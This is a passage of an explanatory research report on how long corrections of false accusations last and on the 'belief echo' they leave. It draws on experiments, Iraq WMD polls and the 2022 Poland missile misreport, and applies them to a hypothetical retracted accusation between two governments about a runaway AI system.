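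Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* that studies often find the effects of corrections fade within days or weeks. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts* describes research in which the effects weakened after about five to seven days. It recommends following a fact-check with short reminders to consider whether claims are accurate.

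### What makes a corrected belief last

The wording of a correction affects how long its effect lasts. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, asked Americans to rate the accuracy of true and false headlines, showed them corrections of some false ones, and asked for new ratings. They tested 351 people again after a week and another 369 after a month. Some corrections repeated the false detail and labeled it false, some gave only the true detail, and some gave both.

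All three kinds of correction lowered belief in the false headlines. Belief then rose again in every case, but it stayed below the level for uncorrected false headlines. Corrections that gave both details were the most effective after a week and after a month. Those that only labeled the false detail worked just as well at first, but after a month they were no more effective than the third kind. The corrections with both details were on screen for 16 seconds instead of 8, so the extra reading time may explain part of their advantage.

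Belief returned mostly when people no longer recognized that a headline had been corrected. When people confidently recognized a headline as corrected on the first day but not a month later, their belief in it returned to about where it had started. Forgetting may not be the whole cause, however, since people may find it harder to remember a correction of something they were inclined to believe.

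In the same experiments, belief in the uncorrected false headlines did not fall over a month, and if anything it rose slightly. But participants reread each headline every time they rated it, which probably kept the claims fresh in their memory. Belief in a claim that nobody repeats might fade much faster.

### Corrections from AI systems

Many people would now ask a chatbot whether A's accusation was true. Unlike a press statement, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for believing the accusation, so its corrections might last longer.

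The best-known test involved conspiracy theories, which are closer to a concealment claim than most of the claims in this research. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) describes how Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 believers discuss their theory with an AI system in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still present two months later. In a follow-up study by the same team, the conversations stopped working when the AI system had to persuade people without facts or rational arguments. This dependence on facts and arguments would be a handicap in B's case, where a chatbot might have little to offer beyond A's short statement and B's denial.

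Corbett and Tangen adapted the method to myths about psychology, such as the idea that people use only 10 percent of their brains. They recruited 375 people and identified the myth each believed most strongly. Some then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. Others read a textbook-style passage about it, and the rest chatted with Claude about an unrelated subject. The table gives the average belief in the myth, on a scale from 0 to 100, among participants who completed every survey.

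| | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

Right after the session, people who had discussed the myth were 33 points below those who had chatted about something else. Two months later the gap was 18 points, so about 55 percent of the effect remained. For the textbook passage, a little under 40 percent remained. Both are well above the 3 percent and 28 percent that the two curves in the previous table would give at two months.

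Most of the apparent fading came from the uncorrected group, whose belief in the myth fell on its own. That fall accounts for 10 of the 15 points by which the gap shrank, and the corrected group's drift back toward the myth accounts for the other 5. Part of the uncorrected group's fall is probably a statistical artifact, because the researchers selected each person's highest rating, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time. The 66 and 50 percent from the election experiments also describe a gap between two groups, so they could reflect changes in the uncorrected group as well.

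Corbett and Tangen conclude that the effects of the AI dialogue and the textbook passage converged over time, because the difference between them was no longer statistically significant at two months. But the AI group's lead shrank only from about 10 points to about 9. It seems more likely that the dialogue kept most of its advantage and that the smaller follow-up sample made this harder to confirm. This evidence suggests that dialogue has a larger lasting effect because its initial effect is larger, with little sign that the effect fades more slowly.

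Other chatbot studies look less promising, but they mainly measure whether people learn to judge claims for themselves. Someone could fail to learn that and still remember that a particular accusation was false. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested corrections of real photographs with false captions in the United States, India and Singapore. A chatbot that questioned participants step by step before giving its verdict produced the largest immediate gain in telling true items from false ones, but the gain was small (*d* of about 0.10) and no advantage remained a week later. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month and found that their unaided accuracy on new items fell by 15.3 percent.

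Corrections of specific beliefs lasted better in a field experiment with 434 women in India, many of whom could not read easily. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed them AI-generated videos that rejected common health myths and explained the facts. The reduction in false belief held for three weeks and was about twice as large when the presenter looked like a woman from the viewer's own community. If this applies to other subjects, people in A might respond better to a correction from someone they see as one of their own.

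### When officials repeat a claim for weeks

Nearly all of these studies use claims about politics, health or psychology, and the experiments that planted a false claim usually showed it to people once. A's accusation had a government's backing and was in the news for three weeks, so a 4-point effect from a Facebook post may be a poor guide to such a case.

The doubt is justified when it comes to the size of the claim's effect. Repetition can make false headlines seem truer even when they carry a warning label, according to a study that Wahlheim and colleagues cite. The experiments also measure only the effect of one more exposure, since many people in the comparison groups had probably already seen the claims. In the four-country study, that extra exposure raised false belief by less than 0.07 points on the five-point scale. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from misinformation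 may appear only after people have seen a lot of it.

Repeated exposure to a false claim may also make a correction less effective. In the election experiments, Republicans responded less than Democrats to fact-checks that contradicted their own side's claims. One explanation Coppock and colleagues suggest is that Republicans had already seen those claims more often, which made the false beliefs harder to correct.

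It is less clear that repetition makes a claim fade more slowly after a correction, because these experiments did not vary how often people heard it. The subject of the claim does not seem to be the main problem, since the COVID-19 fact-checks covered an accusation against a foreign government and worked well at first. Their effects may have disappeared because news and rumors about the virus kept coming. A's case could be better in this respect, because its government stops making the accusation on March 23. But if politicians and commentators in A keep repeating it, the public will hear it every week after a single correction.

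A could repeat its correction too. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that each repetition would lower belief again, but not permanently. Few governments would want to keep reminding the public of their own mistake.

To measure this directly, researchers would have to mislead people for weeks and then leave some of them uncorrected for years. The election researchers were unwilling to leave people uncorrected for even one week. Evidence on longer periods therefore has to come from surveys taken after real events, such as the polls about Iraq's weapons, and these have no comparison group that never heard the accusation.

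## What happens to opinion of the accused

Another reader of the payments story may stop believing the accusation entirely. In April she tells a pollster that no AI system shut down the payments and that B hid nothing. But she rates her trust in B's government at 45 out of 100, and in February she would have rated it at 50. The 5-point drop that remains (an invented figure) is a belief echo.

### How opinion can outlast belief

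Psychologists found a similar effect long before they studied political accusations. *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere* (Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler) describes a 1975 experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. The experimenters then told them that the scores were unrelated to their performance. Participants accepted this, but the scores still affected how they rated their own ability, and also influenced people who had watched them. One explanation is that they had already thought of reasons for a high or low score, and those reasons still seemed true after the score was discredited.

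This was not a strict test, because telling people that a score was random does not tell them it was wrong. In a stricter test in 2007, Cobb had participants read that a fictitious politician had apparently broken campaign finance law, and then that somebody else's accounting error had created the whole impression. They agreed that he was completely innocent, but still rated him lower than people who had never heard the accusation did.

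*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reported three experiments in which negative political information continued to affect opinions after it was discredited, even when the correction came immediately. In one, described in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018), some participants read a news article that contained a false claim about a candidate and then a correction, some read the article without the correction, and the rest saw neither the claim nor the correction. The correction completely removed belief in the claim, but people who had read the claim still rated the candidate lower than people who had not.

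*Belief Echoes* (2014), Thorson's earlier doctoral dissertation, describes two ways this result can arise. In the first, which is automatic, a piece of bad news affects people's feelings more than its correction does. Experiments on first impressions fit this account. According to SPSP's *Can We Undo Our First Impressions*, people often still react spontaneously to photographs of a person in line with a first impression they no longer believe.

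The other route is deliberate. A person knows that the claim is false but reasons that other bad things about the candidate are now more likely to be true. Thorson found that automatic echoes occurred regardless of the candidate's party, while deliberate ones were more likely when the claim fitted a person's political views.

The deliberate route is not always bad reasoning. Suppose the reader thought in February that there was a 30 percent chance that B's government habitually hides accidents. If false accusations fall on secretive governments twice as often as on open ones, then even a false accusation is some evidence of secrecy, and Bayes' rule gives:

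(0.30 × 2) / (0.30 × 2 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.46

Secretive governments probably attract more mistaken suspicion, because outsiders cannot see what they are doing. But rivals also attract it, whether or not they are secretive. If the reader thinks A would have drawn the same conclusion just as readily about any rival, the false accusation gives her no evidence about B, and her estimate should stay at 30 percent.

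### Candidates cleared of misconduct

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, measured over two days how long a false accusation affects opinion of the accused after it is corrected. They invented 27 candidates, basing each on a real politician who had faced a false accusation. The accusations ranged from bribery to foreign influence.

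American participants read a short biography of each candidate and then two mock social media posts. For a third of the candidates, the first post made an accusation and the second, from a reputable news source, refuted it and explained how the false story had arisen. For another third, a neutral post followed the accusation. For the rest, both posts were neutral. Each participant saw all three kinds of candidate, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings of cleared candidates with their ratings of candidates nobody had accused.

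The table shows the gap between those two ratings as an effect size (*d*). The last column is the persistence share, calculated from the effects of refuted and unrefuted accusations in the two experiments.

| When people rated the candidates | First experiment (437 people) | Second experiment (517 people) | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after reading | 0.56 | 0.50 | about 25% |
| 20 to 30 minutes later | 0.27 | 0.27 | 40–44% |
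| Two days later (402 people) | – | 0.27 | 39% |

The share rises because unrefuted accusations lost most of their effect within half an hour, while the smaller effect of the refuted ones shrank less. People may have been mixing up some of the 27 candidates by then. After the first half hour, neither effect changed much.

These values of *d* make the echo look larger than it is. Each is the average gap divided by how much the gap varied from person to person, so they are not comparable with the *d* of 0.69 in the French warehouse experiment. In pilot tests, cleared candidates scored about 9 points lower than unaccused ones right after people read the posts, but only about 2 points lower later. When people had to choose between a cleared candidate and an unaccused one, they chose the cleared one 46 to 48 percent of the time. That difference could decide a close election, but it does not amount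 to a ruined reputation.

Two days later, people remembered the accusations better than similar neutral posts, but remembered the refutations no better than neutral posts. This difference had not appeared after half an hour. Cohen and colleagues suggest that accusations provoke more emotion, which helps people retain them.

Forgetting the refutation does not explain the echo, however. Cleared candidates still got lower ratings, including after two days, when the analysis counted only those for whom a participant could later pick out exactly which posts had appeared. The results for choices were less clear, because few participants remembered enough to be included. Forgetting could still add to the damage over several months, since people remember accusations better than refutations and some would recall only the charge.

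The echo in the immediate ratings was larger among younger people, people who said they trusted their intuition, and people who knew less about how digital media work. It was about the same size for Democrats and Republicans.

### Evidence that people can forgive completely

Other experiments have found no lasting damage after an accusation is withdrawn. In *Did he or didn’t he*, three groups of about 300 Americans each read 27 statements about a man named John. Most were mundane, such as that he liked to sing in the car. One accused him of something bad, and for some participants a later statement withdrew it. Participants then rated how likable he was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each accusation lowered his rating compared with a group that never read it.

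| Accusation against John | Drop without a retraction | Drop after a retraction | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Kicked his dog in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 | 21% |
| Cut down his neighbors' tree | 0.69 | none (0.08 higher) | none |

Only the 0.31 for the dog was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the researchers describe their evidence as mixed. But about a fifth of the damage remained in both of the first two experiments, so their results agree better than that suggests. The remaining damage may have been detectable in the second only because the accusation did twice as much damage to begin with. The third experiment's result went in the opposite direction. Combining all three gives an average drop of 0.13, with a plausible range from a drop of 0.35 to a gain of 0.09, so the true echo could be small or absent. Four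 earlier experiments by the same team had found no echo.

The researchers had expected the effect of an accusation to last longer when it fit other information about the person, so they added a fitting detail to each story, for example that John and his wife had seen a marriage therapist. This did not reliably produce an echo. They now suspect that an echo depends on whether the accusation fits a group the person belongs to. They report that in Thorson's work, a false claim that a politician had taken donations from a convicted felon left an echo only when the politician came from the other party. In another of their own studies, a withdrawn diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected opinions of a patient, perhaps because it matched a common stigma.

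Not all the evidence supports this idea. Ecker and Rodricks told people that a student had slapped his girlfriend, then withdrew the claim. The claim had no lasting effect on people's impression of him, even when his name suggested a background stereotypically associated with domestic violence. Cohen's study gave few signs of the candidates' parties, and the echo still appeared, although a low opinion of politicians in general could have made the accusations fit what people already believed.

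Cohen and colleagues explain the conflicting results differently. Their participants read two posts about each of many candidates, which left little attention for revising any one impression, whereas John's readers thought about one man for several minutes. Most people who hear about a foreign government's troubles are probably more like Cohen's participants.

### Well-known politicians

In the election experiments on PolitiFact's fact-checks, participants also rated how warmly they felt toward the politicians and groups that the false claims were about. One claim, for example, accused Amy Coney Barrett of having made homophobic remarks. Coppock, Thorson and colleagues found that the false claims lowered these ratings and the fact-checks raised them, but each by less than half a point out of 100.

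This leaves almost no change in opinion that could persist as an echo. The experiments with invented candidates could still be right, because participants knew nothing about those candidates except a biography and two posts. By the autumn of 2020, most Americans had settled views of the main political figures, and one more post could hardly change those views.

### Withdrawn praise

People may also misjudge how much a false claim has influenced them. Cobb and colleagues tested this with a fictitious state senator, Michael Davis, whom students rated on a 10-point scale. Some students read that he had blocked a bill to pay for students' college costs, and others read that he had sponsored it. They then read in a correction that the newspaper had confused him with another senator named Davis.

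The false blame lowered his average rating from 6.5 to 4.5, and the correction brought it back to only 6.0. The false praise raised his rating from 6.6 to 7.5, but after the correction it fell to 5.3. The withdrawn praise did him more harm than the withdrawn blame, although the newspaper made the mistake both times.

Cobb and colleagues think that people try to subtract a claim's influence after learning it was false, but have to guess how large that influence was. In their view, people correct too little for bad news because they underestimate its influence, and too much for good news because they overestimate it.

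The evidence for over-correction is stronger than the evidence for under-correction. Over-correction appeared in three experiments with more than 1,500 students, and it persisted when the correction pointed out that Davis had not yet been in the legislature, so nobody could blame him for failing to sponsor the bill. Under-correction was no longer detectable among students who rated both senators. Their ratings of Davis fell from 6.6 to 3.9, then rose to 6.4.

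If the same applies to governments, A should be careful about making amends. If A's correction praised B's openness during the outage and A later had to retract that praise, B could end up with a worse reputation than if A had never praised it.

### From persons to states

None of these experiments measured opinion of a foreign country, so applying them to B is an inference. The COVID-19 fact-checks corrected an accusation against China, but those results measure belief in the accusation, not opinion of China.

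Many people in A already dislike B. Someone who rates B at 10 out of 100 can lower that rating by only 10 points, so the accusation may hardly show up in opinion polls. People in A also have a settled view of B, as American voters do of a famous politician, and one more claim will not change it much.

But the accusation also fits what people in A already believe, which makes the deliberate kind of echo more likely. The accusation's main effect may be to make the next charge against B easier for them to believe. Researchers could test this by presenting a new accusation to people who had heard the withdrawn one and people who had not, then comparing how many in each group believed it.

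Ratings of B's government might drop most in countries that have no quarrel with B. People there may know almost as little about that government as Cohen's participants knew about the candidates, and their opinion has further to fall because fewer of them were hostile to begin with.

A's charge against B also differs from the accusations against John in that it concerns an event as well as a party, which could make it last longer. *Did he or didn't he* suggests that retractions work better for persons than for events because an event needs a cause, whereas people can explain someone's behavior in many ways. The payments really did stop, and anyone who still blames the runaway system for that has a reason to keep a low opinion of B. A convincing alternative cause should then help B's reputation as well as correct the record.

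The form of the charge may matter too. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found in experiments with paid participants that false stories still had a substantial effect on beliefs after people learned they were false, while false numbers had little or no effect. A's charge was a story about an escape from a laboratory and a cover-up. If opinion follows belief here, that story would do B more lasting harm than a false statistic about its safety record.

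In most of the experiments that found an echo, between a fifth and two-fifths of the initial damage remained. If three weeks of official accusations lowered opinion of B by 10 points in a neutral country (an invented figure), 2 to 4 points might remain shortly after a full withdrawal. Cohen and colleagues stopped measuring after two days, so their results cannot show how much of the damage would be left by the summer.

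## Who withdraws the claim, and whether the audience believes them

Most of the corrections described so far came from sources that readers had little reason to doubt, such as fact-checkers and reputable news outlets. But the March 23 statement came from A, the government that had made the false charge and might have had its own reasons for dropping it. People who heard the statement had to decide whether A was admitting a mistake or doing B a favor.

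### Retracted reports from the Iraq War

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, officials often took back reports within days. On March 27, for example, British Prime Minister Tony Blair claimed that Iraqi forces had executed coalition soldiers who had surrendered. British defense officials substantially qualified the accusation the next day.

Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues (2005), in *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation*, tested how people in three countries dealt with such retractions. Between mid-April and early May 2003, 872 people at universities filled in a questionnaire, 302 in the United States and 158 in Australia, both in the coalition, and 412 in Germany, which opposed the war. The questionnaire listed 12 reports, of which four were true. Another four had first appeared as fact and were later retracted or corrected, including the executions and the surrender of an entire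 Iraqi division. The researchers made up the other four, such as a story that Iraqi troops had poisoned a water supply station outside Baghdad.

Participants rated how likely each report was to be true, from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true). On later pages, they rated how sure they were that somebody had since retracted it.

| | Germany | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in true reports | 3.02 | 3.13 | 3.02 |
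| Belief in retracted reports | 1.98 | 2.16 | 2.51 |
| Belief in invented reports | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| Link between certainty of a retraction and belief in the retracted report | −.42 | −.27 | −.02 |
| Thought that weapons of mass destruction had turned up in Iraq | 5% | 17% | 34% |

A negative number in the fourth row means that people who were surer of a retraction believed the report less. This was true of Germans and Australians, but among Americans the retraction made no difference. On average, the 62 Americans who remembered the retracted reports and knew about the retractions still rated the reports as true, while the 50 Germans who did so rated them as false. The 29 Australians in this group answered much like the Germans, but there were too few of them to be sure.

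Lewandowsky and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how people saw the war. Participants had rated the importance of six possible reasons for it, from 0 to 4. Americans gave the official reason, destroying weapons of mass destruction, an average of 3.14, compared with 2.38 among Australians and 1.96 among Germans. The researchers treated a low rating for this reason as a sign of suspicion. When they analyzed the three countries together, only suspicious people tended to believe a claim less the more certain they were that it had been retracted. Adding nationality to the analysis raised the share of the variation in belief that it explained from 31 to only 35 percent.

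The researchers concluded that suspicion was the main factor in whether people responded to retractions, whatever their country. This slightly overstates the result, because Germans and Australians still responded more than equally suspicious Americans did. The researchers also could not assign people to be suspicious, and opponents of the war may simply have welcomed the retractions, since all four retracted reports made Iraq look brutal or close to defeat.

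Still, the result suggests that a retraction works best on people who already doubted the accuser's motives, since they can already explain why the false report appeared. In A's case, these would be people who think A exaggerates the danger from B. They were also the least likely to believe the accusation in March.

### Polls about Iraq's weapons

National polls gave similar results. *War poll uncovers fact gap* (Davies) reported that a third of Americans thought US forces had found weapons of mass destruction, and 22 percent thought Iraq had used chemical or biological weapons. *Misinformation and the "war on terror"* (Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues, 2009) cites polls from the year after the invasion in which 20 to 40 percent of Americans still believed the weapons existed, although their absence had become public knowledge.

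Belief did not fall steadily after that. The table combines figures from four sources: WorldPublicOpinion.org's *Two in Three Americans Call Iraq a War of Choice, Not Necessity* (2006); a report on two Harris polls, *Percentage of Americans Believing Iraq had WMD Rises* (2006); Fairleigh Dickinson University PublicMind's *Ignorance, Partisanship Drive False Beliefs about Obama, Iraq*; and HuffPost's *Americans Say 2-to-1 That We Never Should Have Invaded Iraq* (2018).

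| Date of poll | What people believed | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Iraq had the weapons or a major program to develop them | 49% |
| February 2005 | Iraq had the weapons | 36% |
| March 2006 | Iraq had the weapons or a major program to develop them | 41% |
| July 2006 | Iraq had the weapons | 50% |
| December 2014 | US forces found an active weapons program | 42% |
| March 2018 | Iraq had the weapons | 22% |

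The questions differ too much to combine these figures into a single trend. In 2018, for example, 15 years after the invasion, 34 percent of people said they were not sure, and a third of those who gave an opinion still believed in the weapons. Pollsters repeated two of the questions, and belief fell from 49 to 41 percent on one and rose from 36 to 50 percent on the other.

The rise came shortly after two Republican lawmakers released parts of a classified report in June 2006. The report described about 500 munitions found in Iraq that contained degraded mustard gas or sarin. Intelligence officials told reporters anonymously that the munitions probably dated from before the 1991 Gulf War and were unusable. Some people may have been thinking of these old shells when they told pollsters that Iraq had the weapons. But the timing suggests that a true report can revive a false accusation even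 when it does little to support it. A minor accident at one of B's AI laboratories could likewise revive A's accusation years after A retracted it.

The belief also lasted because most Americans did not think their government had withdrawn the claim. In October 2004, 83 percent thought the Bush administration was still saying that Iraq had had the weapons or a major program, and in the March 2006 poll 69 percent still thought so. Only 16 percent said the United States had admitted its mistake. Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs* (2023) reports that former President George W. Bush later wrote that he was shocked and angry that nobody had found the weapons, while insisting that the invasion had been right.

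The polls therefore measure the damage that remains when an accuser withdraws a claim slowly and only in part, and many people don't notice the withdrawal. A prompt and plain retraction would probably leave less damage.

### Trustworthy and expert sources

The credibility of whoever makes a correction depends on their expertise, meaning their ability to know the truth, and their trustworthiness, meaning their willingness to tell it. A's intelligence service may have plenty of expertise but seem untrustworthy to many people.

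In the first experiment of *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) had 53 Australian students read short news stories that each blamed somebody for an event. One story blamed a mining company for killing fish in a river. Near the end, a named person briefly denied the claim without giving any evidence. The researchers separately varied this person's expertise and trustworthiness. Afterwards, students answered questions such as whether the company should pay a fine, and the researchers scored how far the answers relied on the original claim, from 0 to 10.

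| Who retracted the claim | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.31 |
| Low expertise, low trustworthiness | 5.04 |
| High expertise, low trustworthiness | 5.19 |
| Low expertise, high trustworthiness | 4.37 |
| High expertise, high trustworthiness | 4.33 |

Retractions from trustworthy sources lowered reliance on the claim by about one point, while those from untrustworthy sources had no detectable effect, however expert the source was. This agrees with earlier experiments by Guillory and Geraci, in which somebody retracted a report that a politician had taken a bribe.

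A second experiment, with 68 students, did not find the same pattern. Reliance on the claim averaged 3.13 among students who never read it and 4.93 among those who read it without a retraction. Neither retraction reduced it: the average was 5.24 after one from a trustworthy source and 5.88 after one from an untrustworthy source. The students had to rate the credibility of every message as they read. Ecker and Antonio suspect that this made them unusually skeptical of the retractions, but acknowledge that they are speculating.

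The evidence that trustworthiness matters is fairly good but not conclusive. The evidence on expertise is weaker, since finding no effect among 53 students does not rule one out. Ecker and Antonio note that expertise may matter more when an organization makes the correction. In some experiments, refutations from health agencies worked better than refutations from individuals, although one from the news agency Reuters worked as well as one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

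People who doubt a retraction are more likely to suspect deceit than error. In another study by Guillory and Geraci, most participants thought a retraction corrected an honest mistake, but a substantial minority thought it might be a cover-up, and this minority relied more on the original claim. This is a particular danger with accusations of concealment, because anyone who believes that B is hiding an accident can easily believe that A has now agreed to help hide it.

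A's correction has an advantage because it comes from the accuser. In Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim. The corrector's credibility in general had no significant effect, which Ecker and Antonio call counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that accusers lose face by withdrawing a charge, so people take a withdrawal seriously even from an accuser they do not much admire.

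### When it is reasonable to keep believing

A retraction is also a claim, and it may be less reliable than the one it withdraws. Psychologists have often treated continued belief in a retracted claim as an error, but *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) calls continued influence rational when the retractor is less credible than the original source.

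The argument is easiest to follow in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the charge is true / chance of this evidence if it is false)

Suppose that in February an observer in a third country puts the chance that B is hiding a serious AI accident at 5 percent. She believes A is ten times as likely to make such an accusation if it is true as if it is false. After A's announcement on March 2, her odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 percent.

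The table shows what could happen next. Each row starts from 34 percent, and all the inputs are illustrative.

| What happens next | Chance if the charge is true | Chance if the charge is false | Observer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B denies the charge | 0.95 | 1 | 33% |
| A retracts it, apparently because it was wrong | 0.05 | 0.6 | 4% |
| A retracts it, perhaps for diplomatic reasons | 0.3 | 0.6 | 21% |
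| A says nothing more | 0.95 | 0.4 | 56% |

B's denial again hardly matters. A's retraction can matter a great deal, because governments seldom withdraw a true accusation against a rival. If the observer thinks A would withdraw a true accusation only 5 percent of the time, the retraction leaves her slightly less inclined to believe the accusation than she was before A made it.

If she thinks A may have wanted something from B, such as a trade agreement, the same statement is much weaker evidence. At 21 percent, her suspicion is still four times what it was in February, and a little over half of the accusation's effect remains, even though she has reasoned correctly. To bring her back to 5 percent, a retraction has to be as strong as the accusation was, meaning ten times as likely to be made if the charge is false as if it is true.

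The last row shows how A's silence can harm B. If observers expect A to correct most of its mistakes, they will take silence as a sign that the charge was true. (This row uses the same assumptions as the second, so a 0.6 chance of a retraction leaves a 0.4 chance of none.) Silence therefore harms B more when the accuser is known to be usually honest than when it has no such reputation.

This also helps explain why the newspaper reader rejects the charge when a pollster asks about it, but still uses it to explain why B dismissed a laboratory director. She puts the chance that the charge is true at 21 percent, so she thinks it is probably untrue. If she thinks such a dismissal is five times as likely after an accident as without one, the news raises her estimate to 57 percent. Without any accusation, the same news would have raised her estimate from 5 percent to only 21 percent.

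Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, developed this argument more fully with a model that treats a claim and its retraction as contradictory testimony and accounts for how reliable each source seems. They tested it with 101 people with no special training. On average, participants' own assumptions implied that some continued belief was reasonable, and they did continue to rely on the claim. But very few individuals could carry out the full calculation the model requires. People may reach roughly sensible answers by simpler means, or their errors may partly cancel out in the average.

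The rational account cannot explain all of the continued influence effect. In Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, 23 students gave a trustworthy retraction the highest possible credibility rating, but their reliance on the claim still averaged 4.83, far above the 3.13 of students who never read the claim. The account also cannot explain the timing effect in Hey and colleagues' waterworks experiment, because a rational reader would use information about a source even if it arrived late. By contrast, in Ecker and Antonio's first experiment, scores were low, between 2.86 and 3.81, after trustworthy retractions that students strongly believed. The rational account predicts this, but there were only 33 such cases and no comparison with students who had never read the claim.

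In laboratory studies, people probably keep relying on a withdrawn claim partly because they reasonably doubt the retraction and partly because they accept it but fail to use it. A better explanation of what happened helps with both problems, but only evidence that people can check for themselves will help much with doubts about A's motives. A could, for example, publish the message its analysts misread and show how they misread it, so that observers would not have to rely entirely on A's word.

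A retraction also affects how much people trust the accuser. Participants in the study by Desai and colleagues lowered their opinion of sources that contradicted each other, and something similar may have happened to the US government after the invasion of Iraq. In March 2006, 53 percent of Americans thought Bush had deliberately misled people to make the case for war. More in Common's *Operation Iraqi Freedom at 20* (2023) found that 60 percent agreed that political leaders had lied to justify it. These polls followed a long and costly war, so a mistake corrected after three weeks would do much less harm. But if the observer came to think A was only three times as likely to make an accusation when it was true as when it was false, a later warning from A about a real accident would raise her belief from 5 percent to about 14 percent, instead of 34.

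### Three audiences

People in A, in B and in the rest of the world will judge the same retraction from A differently because they started with different suspicions and trust different sources. The next table repeats the calculation for each audience, again with illustrative inputs. Before the accusation, people in A put the chance that B is responsible at 20 percent because B is a rival. People in B put it at 5 percent and think A is only twice as likely to make the accusation if it is true as if it is false.

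| Audience | Before the accusation | After the accusation | After a retraction that seems honest | After a retraction that seems diplomatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in A | 20% | 71% | 17% | 56% |
| People in a third country | 5% | 34% | 4% | 21% |
| People in B | 5% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

Most of the remaining false belief would be in A. A retraction from their own government is about the best evidence people there could get, but only if they think it is sincere. Politicians who built their careers on opposing B have an obvious reason to say that it is insincere and that A's leaders gave in. If that view catches on, the average person in A will still think the charge is more likely true than not. The American polls suggest that belief would split along party lines. In March 2006, 60 percent of Republicans but only 23 percent of Democrats believed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction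 or a program to develop them, according to the report on the Harris polls.

Ecker and Antonio recommend using a variety of messengers whom different audiences trust. In A, the most useful messenger might be a well-known critic of B who has seen the intelligence and agrees that it was wrong. Such a critic would have little reason to clear B unless the charge was false, so the statement would be hard to dismiss as diplomacy.

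People in B who trust their own government hardly believed the accusation, so the retraction mainly confirms to them that A was wrong. But others in B may distrust their government so much that they rely on foreign reports, and A's accusation could have persuaded them more than it persuaded people in A. B's state media will probably publicize the retraction heavily, which could make these people more suspicious that the two governments have made a deal.

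In third countries, what people believe depends largely on which side they trust. A's allies are likely to accept both the accusation and the retraction, while B's allies may never have believed the accusation. Countries with no strong ties to either have the most reason to want an independent source, since both governments have a stake in the answer. A joint inspection could provide one if both governments agreed. Otherwise, most people in these countries will depend on the news organizations that reported the accusation in March.

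## How an accusation spreads in the news and stays in government

An accusation against a foreign state soon appears in news stories and social media posts, and also in intelligence reports, diplomatic protests and briefings for legislators. Journalists have to correct the stories and posts, and officials have to correct the government documents. The two groups may work at very different speeds.

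A news agency and a government took very different amounts of time to correct false accusations against Russia. In November 2022, the Associated Press (AP), whose reports go to thousands of outlets, wrongly reported that Russian missiles had killed two people in Poland. It corrected the report the next day. In August 1997, US officials wrongly suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test in the Arctic, and the CIA took until November to rule one out.

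### A missile in Poland

On November 15, 2022, Russia fired dozens of missiles at Ukraine's energy system. The same day, a missile explosion killed two men at a grain-drying facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometers from the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to respond to an attack on any one of them, so if the missile was Russian, it could have drawn the alliance into the war.

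Semafor, in *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder*, reconstructed AP's mistake from internal messages. At 1:32 p.m. US Eastern time, a reporter told colleagues that a senior US intelligence official had said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. An editor asked whether AP needed a second source. The reporter replied that this was above his pay grade, that he was at a doctor's appointment and that he had nothing more to add. He had also written that a senior manager had vetted the official. The editors took this to mean that the manager had approved the source for this story, which he had not, and AP sent the alert at 1:41.

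AP's rules normally require a second source for anonymous information, as Bauder (2022) explains in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*. The official's tip may have accurately described what senior officials believed in the first minutes after the explosion. If so, the official passed on a guess, which AP's alert then reported as news.

The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland* traces how the claim spread. Reuters repeated it and cited AP. Within minutes, Fox News also blamed a Russian missile, citing its own "senior U.S. official." The two reports seemed to confirm each other, but both officials may have been relying on the same early assessment, and viewers had no way to find out. CNN reported that Poland had confirmed a "Russian-made missile", which was true but misleading, because Ukraine's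 army also uses Russian-made missiles. A CBS reporter said on air that the missiles could have been Russian or Ukrainian, but the network's post promoting his report called the incident a "RUSSIAN MISSILE STRIKE."

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, went further in his address that night, calling the explosion a Russian missile attack on collective security, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. AP added his accusation to its story. Until then, the claim had rested on one unnamed official.

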